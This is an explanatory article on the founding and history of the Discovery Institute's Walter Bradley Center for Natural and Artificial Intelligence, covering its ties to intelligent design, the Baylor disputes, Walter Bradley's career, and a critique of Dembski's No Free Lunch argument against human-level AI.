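# The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence: its founding and history within the Discovery Institute

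## What is the Center, and how does it relate to the institute's intelligent design program?

The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence is a program of the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle. It opened in July 2018. Its staff and fellows argue that human minds differ in kind from machines, and also write about how people can use artificial intelligence (AI) well. Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University in Texas, directs the Center. Marks (2026) still listed the post among his credentials in a notice for a talk that January. The Center's main publication is the website Mind Matters News. According to Mind Matters' *About*, Marks hosts the podcast and the science journalist Denyse O'Leary edits the written content. The Center has also published short books, and it lists COSM, the institute's technology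 conference, among its events.

### The Discovery Institute and intelligent design

Bruce Chapman and George Gilder, a writer on economics and technology, founded the institute in 1990 as a Seattle offshoot of the Hudson Institute, an older conservative think tank then based in Indianapolis. It became independent a year later. Its staff work on regional transport, school choice, free enterprise and homelessness. On homelessness, they oppose Housing First, the policy of housing people without first requiring treatment for addiction or mental illness. The institute is best known, however, for intelligent design.

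Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause explains certain features of life and the universe better than undirected processes such as natural selection do. Its proponents rely mainly on two arguments. The biochemist Michael Behe holds that some machinery in the cell is "irreducibly complex", meaning that it stops working if any part is removed, and that natural selection therefore could not have built it step by step. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who later became the Center's guiding figure, holds that a pattern is evidence of a mind if it is very improbable and also fits some independent description.

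Biologists reply to Behe that the parts of a complex system often had other functions before they became part of it. They reply to Dembski that the improbabilities mean little if he calculates them as though everything had to come together at once, because natural selection preserves small improvements and builds on them. They also object that intelligent design is hard to test, because almost any finding is compatible with a designer whose powers and purposes are unstated. Many organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reject intelligent design, and scientists generally consider it pseudoscience rooted in creationism.

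A federal court took up the question in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*. Parents had sued the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, for ordering that biology students hear a statement presenting intelligent design as an alternative to evolution. In December 2005 Judge John E. Jones III ruled that intelligent design is not science, that it "cannot uncouple itself from its creationist, and thus religious, antecedents", and that the board had therefore violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. He gave much weight to the history of a textbook, *Of Pandas and People*, whose drafters had replaced references to creation with "intelligent design" after the Supreme Court ruled against the teaching of "creation science" in public schools in 1987. The board did not appeal, so the ruling binds only one federal district. The institute now asks schools to teach more about what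 it regards as the unresolved problems of evolutionary theory.

The institute's intelligent design work belongs to the Center for Science and Culture, which the institute set up in 1996. Hostility to materialism had at least as much to do with its founding as biology did. Materialism is the view that everything, including minds, consists of or depends wholly on matter and physical processes. Gilder and his old friend Stephen Meyer, who went on to found the program, had talked over dinner about a think tank to oppose materialism, and in 1995 the institute held a conference called "The Death of Materialism and the Renewal of Culture".

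Three years later the program's staff wrote an internal plan, which leaked in 1999 and became known as the Wedge document. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist and persistent critic of the institute, reproduces its goals on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. One was to defeat "scientific materialism", which the staff blamed for damage to morals, culture and politics. Another was for people to see nature and humanity as God's creation instead of explaining them in materialist terms. The staff hoped that within twenty years design theory would dominate science and be applied in psychology, ethics and philosophy. They have since dismissed talk of the document as an urban legend kept alive by conspiracy theorists. The Center opened in 2018, twenty years after the plan was written. The date alone doesn't show a connection, and artificial intelligence is not among the goals, but a program about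 the mind fits the plan's wider ambition.

### The Center's formal place

The Center has no legal existence of its own, although Mind Matters News describes it as "non-profit". It is part of the Discovery Institute, a charity that files a single Form 990, the yearly tax return for most tax-exempt organizations in the United States, for everything it runs. Intellispect's *Discovery Institute* reproduces the wording of the 2023 return, which lists the Center as "the AI program". The AI program, the Center for Science and Culture, and the Center on Wealth and Poverty, which defends free enterprise on moral grounds, each have their own description, while six other programs share one paragraph. Since charities must describe their three largest programs by expense on the form, the AI program was presumably among the top three that year. Before the Center existed, one of the three was a Technology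 and Democracy Project, which by 2023 was in the shared paragraph.

The two programs address different subjects. The intelligent design program says it wants "long-term scientific and cultural change", according to *Center for Science and Culture*, its appeal on the British giving platform Stewardship. Stewardship's *Discovery Institute* lists more than 40 academic fellows affiliated with the program, in fields from biochemistry to law. Bradley Center's *About the Center* names computer science, business, neuroscience, education and philosophy as the AI program's core disciplines, and does not include evolutionary biology among them.

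| | Center for Science and Culture | Walter Bradley Center |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1996 | 2018 |
| Subject | Evidence for design in nature; criticism of evolutionary theory | Differences between human minds and machines; benefits and harms of AI |
| Audience | Researchers, teachers, students, the general public | General readers and listeners; people in business and technology |
| Output | Research grants, books, curricula, seminars, videos, a news site (*Evolution News* until 2025, now *Science and Culture Today*) | Mind Matters News and its podcast, short books, the COSM conference |

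In practice, the Center's subjects overlap with those of the intelligent design program. For example, a recent Mind Matters item, "Hush! A Forest Organizes Itself in a Non-Darwinian Way", would fit equally well on the program's site.

### Shared people and shared money

Several people have worked on both the Center and intelligent design. Dembski is a senior fellow of the Center for Science and Culture and one of the best-known theorists of intelligent design. Mind Matters' *Walter Bradley Center* (2020), the Center's annual review and appeal for donations, credits his "vision" with guiding the Center. He also joined the institute's board at about the time the Center opened. ProPublica's *Discovery Institute*, a compilation of the tax returns, lists him as an unpaid board member every year from 2018 to 2023 but not in 2017. Marks has edited *BIO-Complexity*, a journal for research on intelligent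 design. O'Leary edits Mind Matters News and has written for *Evolution News*. John West, who has helped run the Center for Science and Culture since 1996, is a vice president of the institute, which houses both programs.

The clearest case of overlap between the two programs is the Center's funding of a book. In that annual review, the Center says it paid in 2020 for a revised and expanded edition of *The Mystery of Life's Origin*, which Walter Bradley had co-written in the 1980s. The book critiques chemical theories of how life began, and advocates of intelligent design treat it as one of their founding texts. It has no evident bearing on artificial intelligence. The Center, which asks donors for money to put machines "in proper perspective", therefore spent some of its funds on the intelligent design program's subject, though the review does not give the amount. This is stronger evidence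 of overlap than shared staff, which might mean only that a small institute uses the people it has.

According to ProPublica, the institute's revenue rose from $5.58 million in 2017 to $8.19 million in 2018, the year the Bradley Center opened, and reached $11.83 million in 2024. Spending figures suggest that this growth had more to do with the intelligent design program, the Center for Science and Culture, than with the Bradley Center. Civic Intelligence's *Discovery Institute*, a machine-made copy of the institute's tax returns, shows total program spending rising from $5.38 million in 2017 to $12.02 million in 2024. The intelligent design program accounted for about 84 percent of that increase, growing from $4.68 million to $10.28 million. More than half of its growth was in grants, which rose from $1.20 million to $4.18 million. Spending on all the other programs together rose from $0.70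 million to $1.74 million.

No separate figure for the AI program turned up in these copies of the returns. The form has a line for one, so its absence doesn't suggest that the institute withheld it. Based on the 2024 numbers, the Center must have spent less than $1.74 million that year, because the Center on Wealth and Poverty and the smaller programs drew on the same sum.

The Center may have attracted donors who then gave to the institute at large, but the returns neither show this nor rule it out. The largest grant listed in Cause IQ's *Discovery Institute* is $2.52 million for general operations from Donors Trust, a fund through which people can give anonymously. At the end of 2024, donors had attached conditions to $8.84 million of the institute's $9.64 million in net assets, but the balance sheet does not break those conditions down by program.

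### Is the Center's purpose religious?

Some of the first outside reactions were friendly but wary. On the eve of the launch, a friend of Bradley's who applied machine learning to problems in biology, chemistry and medicine opened a thread on Peaceful Science, an online forum on science and faith, titled *The Discovery Institute's Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. The writer reported a "split reaction". They were glad to see the institute reach beyond "the anti-evolution drum", and thought that a lack of technical depth might matter less in a debate about values than it had in the debate about origins, but worried that the old quarrels would follow the institute into their own field. Another member, who gave the institute money, agreed that it was better to look forward than to rely on "negative polemic". Both hoped for a fresh start, but the announcement linked in the thread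 ran on *Evolution News*, a hint that the center would not be fully separate from the older debate.

In a scathing July 2023 post on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne called the Center "dedicated to pushing God". He based this on its mission statement, in which he took the phrase "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism" as code for the existence of God.

Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ in kind, and not only in degree, from animals and machines. The institute's separate Center on Human Exceptionalism applies this view to euthanasia, cloning and animal rights, while the Walter Bradley Center applies it to computers. The view fits the Christian teaching that humans bear the image of God, but it does not require belief in a god. An atheist can think that language or moral responsibility sets humans apart in kind, and can also reject materialism. Coyne's translation of the phrase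 is therefore hasty. He is also imprecise when he writes that the institute began in order to spread creationism, because the intelligent design program started several years after the institute was founded.

The mission text he quotes does not mention God, but other statements from the Center are better evidence for his claim. In the 2020 review, the Center's staff commend Bradley for his "passion for God, science, higher education, and human empowerment" and present him as a model of joining faith and learning. They also warn against "an idolatry that would make machines our masters". Marks offers near-death experiences as evidence that the mind is more than the brain. Together with the Wedge document and the money for *The Mystery of Life's Origin*, these statements make it hard to doubt that religious conviction is a large part of why the Center exists.

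"Dedicated to pushing God" still overstates it. The same review lists a book in favour of military AI, podcast episodes on the stock market and on AI in Russia, and a conversation with Bernardo Kastrup, a philosopher who thinks reality is fundamentally mental and does not argue from Christian doctrine. Much of the output is ordinary conservative commentary on technology. A more accurate description would be "a program that religious people run, largely for religious reasons, and that often publishes on other subjects".

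The quality of the Center's arguments is a separate matter from its motives. A believer can give a valid argument that computers do not understand what they process, because the reasons for wanting a conclusion are not premises of the argument. Motive matters more for what readers must take on trust, such as the writers' choice of which studies to cite. On that point, the mission statement is a greater concern than any mention of God, because it already presents human exceptionalism as a truth, and a program that assumes its conclusion is unlikely to publish much against it.

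The Center's arguments about machines also do not depend on intelligent design. Materialists usually reject both, holding that unguided evolution produced the mind and that nothing in principle stops a machine from having one. But a person can accept the first claim and doubt the second, at least for computers as we know them. The philosopher John Searle, for example, thought that brains produce minds by ordinary biology, but argued for decades that running a program is not enough for understanding.

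## Who founded the Center, and why is it named after Walter Bradley?

William Dembski and Robert Marks founded the Center and named it after their friend Walter Bradley. All three had worked at Baylor, a Baptist university in Waco, Texas, where Dembski and Marks each had disputes with the administration over intelligent design. Newspapers and the university recorded those disputes at the time, but the founders are almost the only source on how the Center began.

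### The Michael Polanyi Center

In 1999 Baylor's president, Robert Sloan, set up a research center for Dembski, who had long wanted an intelligent design center at a major university. Dembski named it after Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who had argued that physics and chemistry alone cannot explain living things. Sloan had not consulted the faculty, and many of Baylor's scientists saw the center as creationism under another name. In April 2000 the Faculty Senate voted overwhelmingly to close it. Sloan refused, but agreed to an outside review.

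The eight reviewers issued their report that October. According to *Baylor Releases Polanyi Center Committee Report* (Brumley, 2000), they thought research on the logic of mathematical arguments for design had a legitimate place in discussions of religion and science. They also asked for a faculty advisory committee and told Baylor to drop Polanyi's name, because his views did not suit a program on intelligent design. In *Baylor's Polanyi Center in Turmoil* (2000), the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, wrote that Polanyi had rejected the idea of a creating agent. The organization considered the report lukewarm.

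Dembski declared victory in a press release, saying that the "dogmatic opponents" who had wanted the center closed "have met their Waterloo". By his own account, the administration asked him to withdraw the statement and he refused. Two days after the report came out, Baylor removed him as director. According to Brumley (2000), in *Dembski Relieved Of Duties As Polanyi Center Director*, the head of the institute that housed the center said that the reviewers had stressed working collegially with other faculty, and that Dembski's conduct since then had "compromised his ability to serve". Dembski accused the university of "intellectual McCarthyism", but kept a research post there until 2005.

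### The dispute over Marks's website

During those years Dembski still had some influence on hiring. In Mind Matters' *William Dembski Part I*, a podcast interview with Marks, Dembski recalls that Baylor was looking for strong researchers who were also committed Christians, and that he was the one who first approached Bradley. Bradley arrived around 2002 and soon recruited Marks from the University of Washington, where they had met while Bradley was touring universities to encourage Christian professors to be open about their faith. Marks and Dembski found they shared an interest in probability and computer models of evolution, and began to publish together.

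In 2006 Marks obtained a grant to bring Dembski back as a researcher in his group. Briggs and Maalouf used internal documents to reconstruct what happened for Baylor's student newspaper in November 2007. The $30,000 came from a small family foundation that also gave the Discovery Institute $700,000 that year. Baylor's new president, John Lilley, signed the request, and the attached proposal named Dembski. Dembski moved into an office in November 2006. In December the dean of engineering, Benjamin Kelley, returned the money and ended the appointment, which Dembski learned when his card stopped working at a campus cafeteria.

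A Baylor spokeswoman said the proposal had bypassed academic review. Marks's e-mails show that he had sent it to the university's grants office, whose staff passed it to the fundraising office. He also described the collaboration in an e-mail as "stealth until others made it visible".

The following summer Marks had a website for his Evolutionary Informatics Lab on Baylor's server, with papers by him and Dembski. The lab studied programs that imitate evolution by generating variants, keeping the best and repeating. Marks and Dembski argue that such programs succeed because programmers build information about the goal into them. Some readers take this to imply that natural evolution needs a designer too. On July 20, 2007, Marks talked about the work on a Discovery Institute podcast. About a week later Kelley told him to take the site down, and in early August Baylor removed it.

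In AI and Faith's *Talking with Robert Marks*, Marks says that Baylor closed a site that contained intelligent design work, he hired a lawyer, the regents fired the president, and he has got on well with the university ever since. Baylor gave a different reason for closing the site. *Web site sparks new intelligent design battle at BU* (Woods, 2007), a report for the local daily, quotes John Barry, a vice president, as saying that the only issue was how professors may associate their work with Baylor, and that a historian or an English professor would have been treated the same way. Barry told St. Amant (2007), in *New intelligent design conflict hits BU*, that professors could post research with the backing of their department, school or dean, or work independently and say so. Baylor held that Marks had done neither.

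Baylor's objection to the use of its name had some basis. The site's own description, quoted from Dembski's blog in a reader's comment under Woods's article, refers to "Baylor University's Evolutionary Informatics Laboratory". But Kelley's order to disconnect the site did not mention the university's name. He wrote that he had received "several concerned messages this week" about the interview and a website associated with intelligent design. Earlier that month he had warned Marks that people at Baylor could be hurt by a perception that the university was pursuing "bogus" science. Complaints about intelligent design therefore seem to have prompted the removal, and the naming rules gave Baylor a reason it could defend in public.

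The two sides met with lawyers on August 9, and Marks left thinking that a disclaimer would settle the matter. *Not so fast*, an article in WORLD, a Christian magazine sympathetic to Marks, reports that Baylor's lawyer then asked him to delete the lab's title from every page, remove the name of a graduate student who assisted him, and post a 108-word statement denying institutional support. Marks's lawyer called this overreach. The provost replied that Baylor had not changed its position and that Marks was the one who had failed to honor the agreement. The site stayed online on an outside server.

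The regents fired Lilley in July 2008. According to the Associated Press's *Regents Fire Baylor President* (2008), the board's chairman said Lilley had been unable to unite students, faculty and administrators, but declined to discuss specific failings. Marks doesn't quite say that his own case contributed, and the regents' statement gives no reason to think it did.

The disputes did bring the three men closer. "A band of brothers in conflict you might say", Marks told AI and Faith.

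### How the Center began

Dembski later went into business, building educational software and websites, as COSM's *Bill Dembski* describes. In September 2016 he announced his retirement from intelligent design and ended his formal ties to the movement, according to the biographical entry *William A. Dembski*. The retirement did not last, and a few years later he told Marks on the podcast that he was planning a heavily rewritten edition of *The Design Inference*, his best-known book on the subject.

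The Center came in between. Marks says he and Dembski decided together to launch it, with Marks as director, and that "Bill funded the startup", but he does not say how much Dembski gave. Both men already had close ties to the Discovery Institute, and John West, its vice president, helped them work out how to organize the Center.

In *Launch of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, his speech for the opening, Dembski gives the institute more of the credit. He thanks his colleagues there for "their vision in forming this center" and singles out Bruce Chapman, the institute's co-founder, and Steven Buri, its president, for making the Center a full program. Speeches of thanks tend to be generous, so this need not contradict Marks. Most likely, the two friends had the idea, Dembski provided the money, and the institute provided a legal home and an experienced staff.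 Dembski also sat on the institute's board from 2018, so he helped govern the organization that ran a program he had paid to start, which is fairly common in small charities.

After Baylor, a think tank like the Discovery Institute was attractive because it had no faculty senate to vote against the Center and no dean worried about what other engineers would think. Dembski told the audience that the Center needed a home whose residents "won't be cowed by a materialist culture".

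### The launches in Seattle and Dallas

The institute announced the Center in June 2018 in Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI*, which does not mention Dembski or his money. The article opens with the question of whether people are unique creatures made for a purpose or "meat-clad robots" produced by unguided evolution, then discusses jobs, privacy and addictive products.

The first launch took place on the evening of July 11, 2018 at the Museum of Flight in Seattle. Admission was free. The organizers closed registration when they ran out of room, and they streamed the event online. The program in Mind Matters' *Will the Machines Take Over?* lists Bradley as guest of honor and four speakers: Dembski, Marks, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor and George Montañez, a data scientist at Microsoft. Dembski could not come because his mother was dying, so Marks read his speech for him.

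A second launch followed in Dallas, probably on November 4, 2018. Mind Matters' *Walter Bradley*, an article about Bradley's talk there, gives that date, and the file name of the article's photograph also includes 2018. However, a later Mind Matters podcast notice refers to a panel at "the 2019 launch" in Dallas.

### Walter Bradley

Bradley was born in 1943 and trained as an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin. He worked in materials science, particularly on polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics and many fibers. Marks recalls in an obituary for Mind Matters that Bradley chaired the mechanical engineering department at Texas A&M University and was later a Distinguished Professor at Baylor. At Texas A&M he also offered students a voluntary course on reading and memory. He was a fellow of the Discovery Institute and died on July 2, 2025, aged 81.

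In his later career Bradley worked on appropriate technology, meaning simple technology that suits local needs and resources. While at Baylor he helped organize a trip on which students and faculty spent two weeks building a bridge in Africa. Dembski says the bridge spared residents a daily twenty-mile trek around a river. Bradley then turned to coconut husks, which farmers in many poor countries left on the ground, where they filled with rainwater and bred mosquitoes. He found that fiber from the husks could replace synthetic fiber in car interiors, which gave farmers something to sell. He wanted local people to own and run the resulting businesses so he could step away. Mind Matters' *Why Engineer Walter Bradley (1943-2025) Still Matters* gives Dignity Coconuts, in the Philippines, as an example.

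The economist E. F. Schumacher had made the idea of appropriate technology famous by 1973, so Marks goes too far in calling Bradley one of its founders. But others at Baylor took up Bradley's approach. Brian Thomas, an engineer there, went to Haiti with the Center's sponsorship and set up solar panels so local people could run small businesses charging mobile phones.

Much of what is in print about Bradley comes from people who loved him. The fullest account is *For a Greater Purpose*, a biography by Dembski and Marks that was published by the end of 2020 and includes many pages of tributes. In one of Marks's favorite stories, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer deposing Bradley over Texas biology textbooks asked how a Christian could be objective about science. Bradley answered that the materialist had the narrower view, and that his own question was how God did it, not whether. Marks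 uses the same line about himself in the AI and Faith interview, so the story reflects something of the Center's outlook even if Marks has polished it.

### The Mystery of Life's Origin

Bradley was best known in the intelligent design movement for the book whose 2020 edition the Center paid for. In the mid-1970s a friend tried to interest him in the debate over evolution. Bradley thought a materials scientist had little to offer on living things but could judge claims about the chemistry of non-living matter, so he read the research on how life began. He told the Dallas audience that the papers were "absolutely like science fiction", with many claims and little basis. The book, which he wrote with the chemist Charles Thaxton and the geochemist Roger Olsen, came out in 1984.

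The authors argue from chemistry that useful molecules on the early Earth would have been too dilute, and would have broken down or reacted with the wrong molecules, before they could build anything. They also make a more general argument about entropy and information.

Statistical entropy depends on the number of arrangements open to a system: S = k ln Ω, where Ω is that number and k is a constant. A simplified case shows how the argument uses this formula. Living things build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. If only one sequence works, then going from any sequence to the working one lowers Ω from 10^130 to 1. Entropy falls by about 300k, equivalent to 432 bits of information, and something has to bring about that reduction.

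*The Mystery of Life's Origin* accepts that entropy can fall in one place if energy flows through and entropy rises elsewhere, so it avoids the common mistake of saying that the second law of thermodynamics forbids a natural origin of life. It argues instead that raw energy is not enough without something to direct it. Petrol moves a car only if there is an engine, and a living cell has its own machinery for directing energy. No such machinery existed before life, which leaves the question of what directed the energy then.

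The main scientific objection is that the calculation describes an event that researchers don't propose. Many different sequences can do the same job, and the first useful molecules may have been much shorter than a modern protein. Once some molecule copies itself with occasional errors, selection can accumulate information in small steps, so a specific 100-unit sequence doesn't have to form by luck.

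The book argues that selection needs something that already copies itself, so it cannot explain the first copier. It adds that patterns that form spontaneously, such as crystals, are repetitive, whereas a protein's sequence is more like a message. The point about selection is good, but it leaves open how complex the first copier had to be. In the early 1980s biologists discovered that RNA, a close relative of DNA, can speed up chemical reactions as well as carry a sequence, so one kind of molecule might have done both jobs. Researchers have since evolved RNA molecules in the laboratory that copy other RNA. These findings make it hard to agree with Dembski's claim on the podcast that nothing had changed since the 1980s except that the materialists' problems had got worse. But the Center's writers are right that no account of the whole path from chemistry to life is generally accepted.

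In a closing discussion, the authors compare alternatives, including the arrival of life from space, and favor a creator beyond the cosmos. An obvious objection is that a gap in chemical explanations is not evidence for a creator. They reply that in human experience intelligent causes produce message-like sequences, and that scientists must use this kind of analogy to explain a single past event they cannot repeat. But the analogy is weak because all the designers in that experience are living creatures, whose own origin is in question.

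The book mattered to Dembski partly because it came from a secular press, which Bradley had insisted on. Dembski says most earlier attacks on theories of life's origin had come from creationists who believed in a young Earth, and critics could dismiss those attacks as religion.

### Why the Center has his name

Marks's explanation for the name is simply that he and Dembski admired Bradley. Dembski says the same at length in his speech, admitting that he finds it hard to speak of Bradley "in less than hagiographic terms". The choice also avoided the trouble with Polanyi, because Bradley shared the founders' views and was able to attend the party.

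Dembski also argues that Bradley's career matched the Center's plans. This is plainly true for education and for technology in poor countries, but the link to artificial intelligence is much weaker. Dembski credits Bradley with "seminal research" on natural and artificial intelligence, but the work he cites is the origin-of-life book and the study of polymers, neither of which is about computers.

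The article on the Dallas launch links Bradley to the Center in a different way. Bradley told the audience that an established researcher had once approached him at a conference and said that he himself should have written the book. The researcher had not done so because his group depended on NASA funding. The article says the Center's fellows face much the same situation with "vast, heady claims" that computers will soon duplicate human thought. It says these claims also spread because so many people are invested in them.

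This is a fair warning about hype, since researchers and companies do gain from exciting predictions. But people who gain from a claim can still be right, and the Center's own fellows have a stake in the opposite claim. Bradley's anecdote is also weaker than it sounds, because the unnamed researcher's agreement that the field needed a different theory doesn't imply that no chemical theory could work. The article makes a similar leap when it goes from calling the claims about computers unrealistic to suggesting that they are impossible.

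Claims about AI are also easier to test than claims about the origin of life. Life began billions of years ago and left little trace of how, so an exaggerated claim about its origin can survive for decades. Engineers can build a machine and see what it does, so overconfident claims about what AI can or cannot do fail in public.

Bradley ended his talk by citing as a success a recent Texas textbook that treated the Miller–Urey experiment more cautiously than older textbooks did. The experiment, done in the 1950s, produced amino acids by passing sparks through a mixture of gases. The article credits the textbook's caution partly to Bradley's book and expresses the hope that the Center can have a similar effect on beliefs about "thinking computers". But geochemists had their own reasons for caution, because they had come to doubt that the early atmosphere was as rich in hydrogen as the experiment's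 gas mixture.

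## What did the Center set out to do, and does its founding argument hold?

The Center set out to defend the view that human minds differ in kind from machines and to help people live well as machines take over more work. Dembski thought the second aim mattered more, but he spent much of his speech for the July 2018 launch arguing for the first. His argument relies on a mathematical theorem that does not support his conclusion.

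### The mission statement

The Bradley Center's mission is for its staff to explore "the benefits as well as the challenges" of AI, so the Center is not against the technology. They are to do this in light of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", which means judging AI from a position they already hold.

The wording assumes the Center's main conclusion, and "enduring" implies that no future machine could change it. The June 2018 announcement was more open and posed the question of whether computers can host minds "in any meaningful sense". Mind Matters now follows that article with a donation request that includes the phrase about an enduring truth.

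The Center adds that people know "at a fundamental level that they are not machines", and that "faulty thinking" leads some to deny it. This claim is hard to dispute because the Center can attribute any denial to faulty thinking. People's certainty is also weak evidence that they are not machines, since a very complicated machine that could not observe its own workings might feel equally sure that it was not one.

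### Areas of focus and programs

Two of the Center's seven areas of focus are theoretical: the fundamental differences between natural and artificial intelligence, and the limits of AI. The other five are more practical:

- teaching methods that help people learn and work with machines
- research on the skills people need for meaningful work
- business opportunities that arise from "nonalgorithmic" human creativity
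- digital wellness, meaning healthy habits in the use of technology
- appropriate technology and entrepreneurship in developing countries

The item on creativity also assumes that people can do things that no algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, can do. That assumption is disputed, whereas the Center's claim that computers cannot do anything nonalgorithmic is close to true by definition.

The Center groups its work into four programs. Under communication, it offers experts a platform and challenges both those who expect machines to save humanity and those who expect them to replace it. Under research, it plans to pay for books, papers and perhaps conferences. Under education, it wants to develop ways of teaching people to keep learning as technology changes. Under application, it hopes to put technology to use in neglected places, and says it sponsors competitions for entrepreneurs in poorer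 countries. Much of this is intention, and the Center's wording is firmest for communication.

### The launch speech

Dembski said in the speech that the Center would fall short of its promise if it only won arguments with people like the philosopher Nick Bostrom or Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts that humans will merge with machines. By "strong AI" he meant the view that machines will match and then exceed human intelligence. Philosophers often use the term for a different view, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, and a machine could exceed human intelligence without having one.

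He wanted the Center "to do and build", and named four themes. Digital wellness means keeping one's peace of mind when social media compete with meeting people in person. Education covers what to study, and how, to "stay ahead of machines" and keep meaningful full-time work. Appropriate technology should let people thrive as individuals and communities rather than as cogs in a system. Entrepreneurship should help people in poor countries start businesses and support themselves.

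Dembski wanted AI's "full development" within ethical limits. He cited Hugh of Saint Victor, a twelfth-century theologian who taught that technology exists to improve life and so helps to restore humanity. As an example of automation, he pointed to McDonald's, where screens had begun to take customers' orders. He thought taking orders had used so little human intelligence that people should seek harder work, and the education to do it, instead of lamenting the change.

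### The master algorithm argument

Dembski's case against strong AI has five steps:

1. The AI of 2018 was a library of narrow methods. Each program, whether it played chess or filtered posts on Facebook, solved one well-defined problem.
2. Human-level intelligence needs more than a library. Something has to choose the right method for whatever problem comes up and adapt it to the circumstances. Dembski calls this a master algorithm.
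3. Researchers had made "zero headway" on a master algorithm and did not know what one would look like.
4. The No Free Lunch theorems show that every problem-solving method has to suit its particular problem, so a universal problem solver cannot exist.
5. Humans nevertheless have a general faculty of this kind, so human intelligence is different from machine intelligence.

He found the same idea in René Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that intelligence is a "universal instrument" while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for every action.

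The third and fourth steps are hard to reconcile. If the theorems rule out a master algorithm, no amount of research could produce one, and the lack of progress hardly matters. Yet Dembski also said of the search for one, "Good luck with that! I'm not saying it's impossible." Readers of the Center's edited text, published as *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*, may miss what he meant, because a paragraph was moved and "Good luck with that!" now follows a description of the Center's own goals.

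### What the No Free Lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version for search in 1997. Take a finite set of points, each with a hidden value, and a method that checks one new point at a time. Let f be a complete assignment of values to the points, a the method, and d the series of values it turns up in its first m checks. The theorem is that the sum

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a),

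taken over every possible f, is the same for every a. In other words, if every assignment of values is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average, and none beats checking points at random.

To see why, suppose there are three points, A, B and C, each with a value of 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a 1. There are eight possible assignments. In the table, 011 means that A is 0 and B and C are 1.

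| First 1 appears on | Checking A, then B, then C | Checking C, then B, then A | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query one | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 4 |
| Query two | 010, 011 | 010, 110 | 2 |
| Query three | 001 | 100 | 1 |
| Never | 000 | 000 | 1 |

The two orders succeed on different assignments, but they have the same overall record as each other and every other order. Choosing where to look next after seeing the first value does no better, because across all eight assignments that value gives no information about the others.

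A small regularity is enough to make one method better than another. Suppose C is always 1, so that only 001, 011, 101 and 111 remain. Checking C first always takes one query. Checking A, then B, then C takes one query in two cases, two in another and three in the last, for an average of 1.75.

The theorem therefore rules out a method that beats the others across all mathematically possible problems. For Dembski's argument to hold, the theorem would have to rule out a method that copes with "the widely varying contingent circumstances of life", which is a much easier task. Those circumstances have a great deal in common, such as objects that persist, causes that have regular effects, and languages that have grammar.

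Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this point about machine learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. In the version of the theorem for learning, every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems, but nearly all of those problems are noise. One measure of structure is how far a computer can compress the data. Real data compress well, while at most about one random string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits.

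To see how far that structure is shared, the team took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the numbers as images, and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks performed well even though the tables had none of the spatial patterns these networks are designed to detect. The researchers attribute this to a general bias toward simple patterns, which they also found in language models, even before training.

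They also address the task Dembski assigns to the master algorithm, which is matching a method to a problem. An engineer can automate the choice by testing many models on examples held back from training and keeping the best one. With 20,000 such examples and 100 million candidate models, Goldblum and colleagues calculate a probability above 99 percent that the best model's score will overstate its accuracy on similar new data by less than 3.4 percentage points. Choosing a method therefore does not require a faculty that machines lack. This does not show how to build human-level intelligence, and they acknowledge that current networks have trouble with some simple repetitive problems.

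### Why the theorem would bind people too

The theorem applies to people as well as computers. A person who checks the three points in the example will have the same average record as any program. This holds even if human thought is not algorithmic, because when all eight assignments are equally likely, the values already seen give no information about the rest. Only someone with another source of information about the hidden values could do better. If the theorem shows that machines cannot have general intelligence, it shows the same about people. If people are general problem solvers because they suit the world they live in, a machine might be one for the same reason.

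Dembski has since proposed another source of information. In his early 2024 essay *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, he compares people to radios, which play music that comes from elsewhere. He suggests that quantum physics leaves room for information to enter the world "from transcendent sources". He also cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had a major insight while stepping onto a bus, with no conscious thought leading up to it.

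But Poincaré had spent more than two weeks on the functions, so his brain may have kept working on the problem without his noticing. Dembski mentions this explanation but prefers to take Poincaré's experience at face value. Yet Poincaré could not tell from a feeling of sudden insight where the insight came from. The fact that physics allows outside information to reach a brain is also not evidence that any does. And if such information can reach a brain through quantum events, Dembski needs to explain why it could not reach a computer, which obeys the same physics.

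### Conservation of information

Dembski and Marks also make an argument they call conservation of information. They accept that a search does better than chance when it is suited to its problem, but ask how anyone found such a search.

Suppose one of eight boxes holds a prize. A blind guess succeeds one time in eight, while a better procedure succeeds half the time. The better procedure is four times as likely to succeed, a gain of 2 bits of information. If the success rates of all available procedures average one in eight, at most a quarter of them can succeed half the time, or the average would be higher. Picking a procedure at random has at most a one in four chance of finding one that good. In Mind Matters' *The Power of Information and the Limits of AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Dembski states the general rule that at least as much information must go in as comes out.

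The mathematics is correct given its assumptions, but it is a rule about where information comes from. It doesn't limit how much information a machine can receive or how widely the machine can apply it. Dembski stresses how much information goes into modern AI. In the essay he calculates that a child who heard 200 words a minute without a break would have heard about a billion by the age of ten, whereas GPT-4 learned from hundreds of billions. People do learn more efficiently than machines, but this difference doesn't limit what machines can eventually do. Dembski also relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who concluded that children are born with much of what they need for language. Under the conservation rule, that inborn capacity also counts as information going in.

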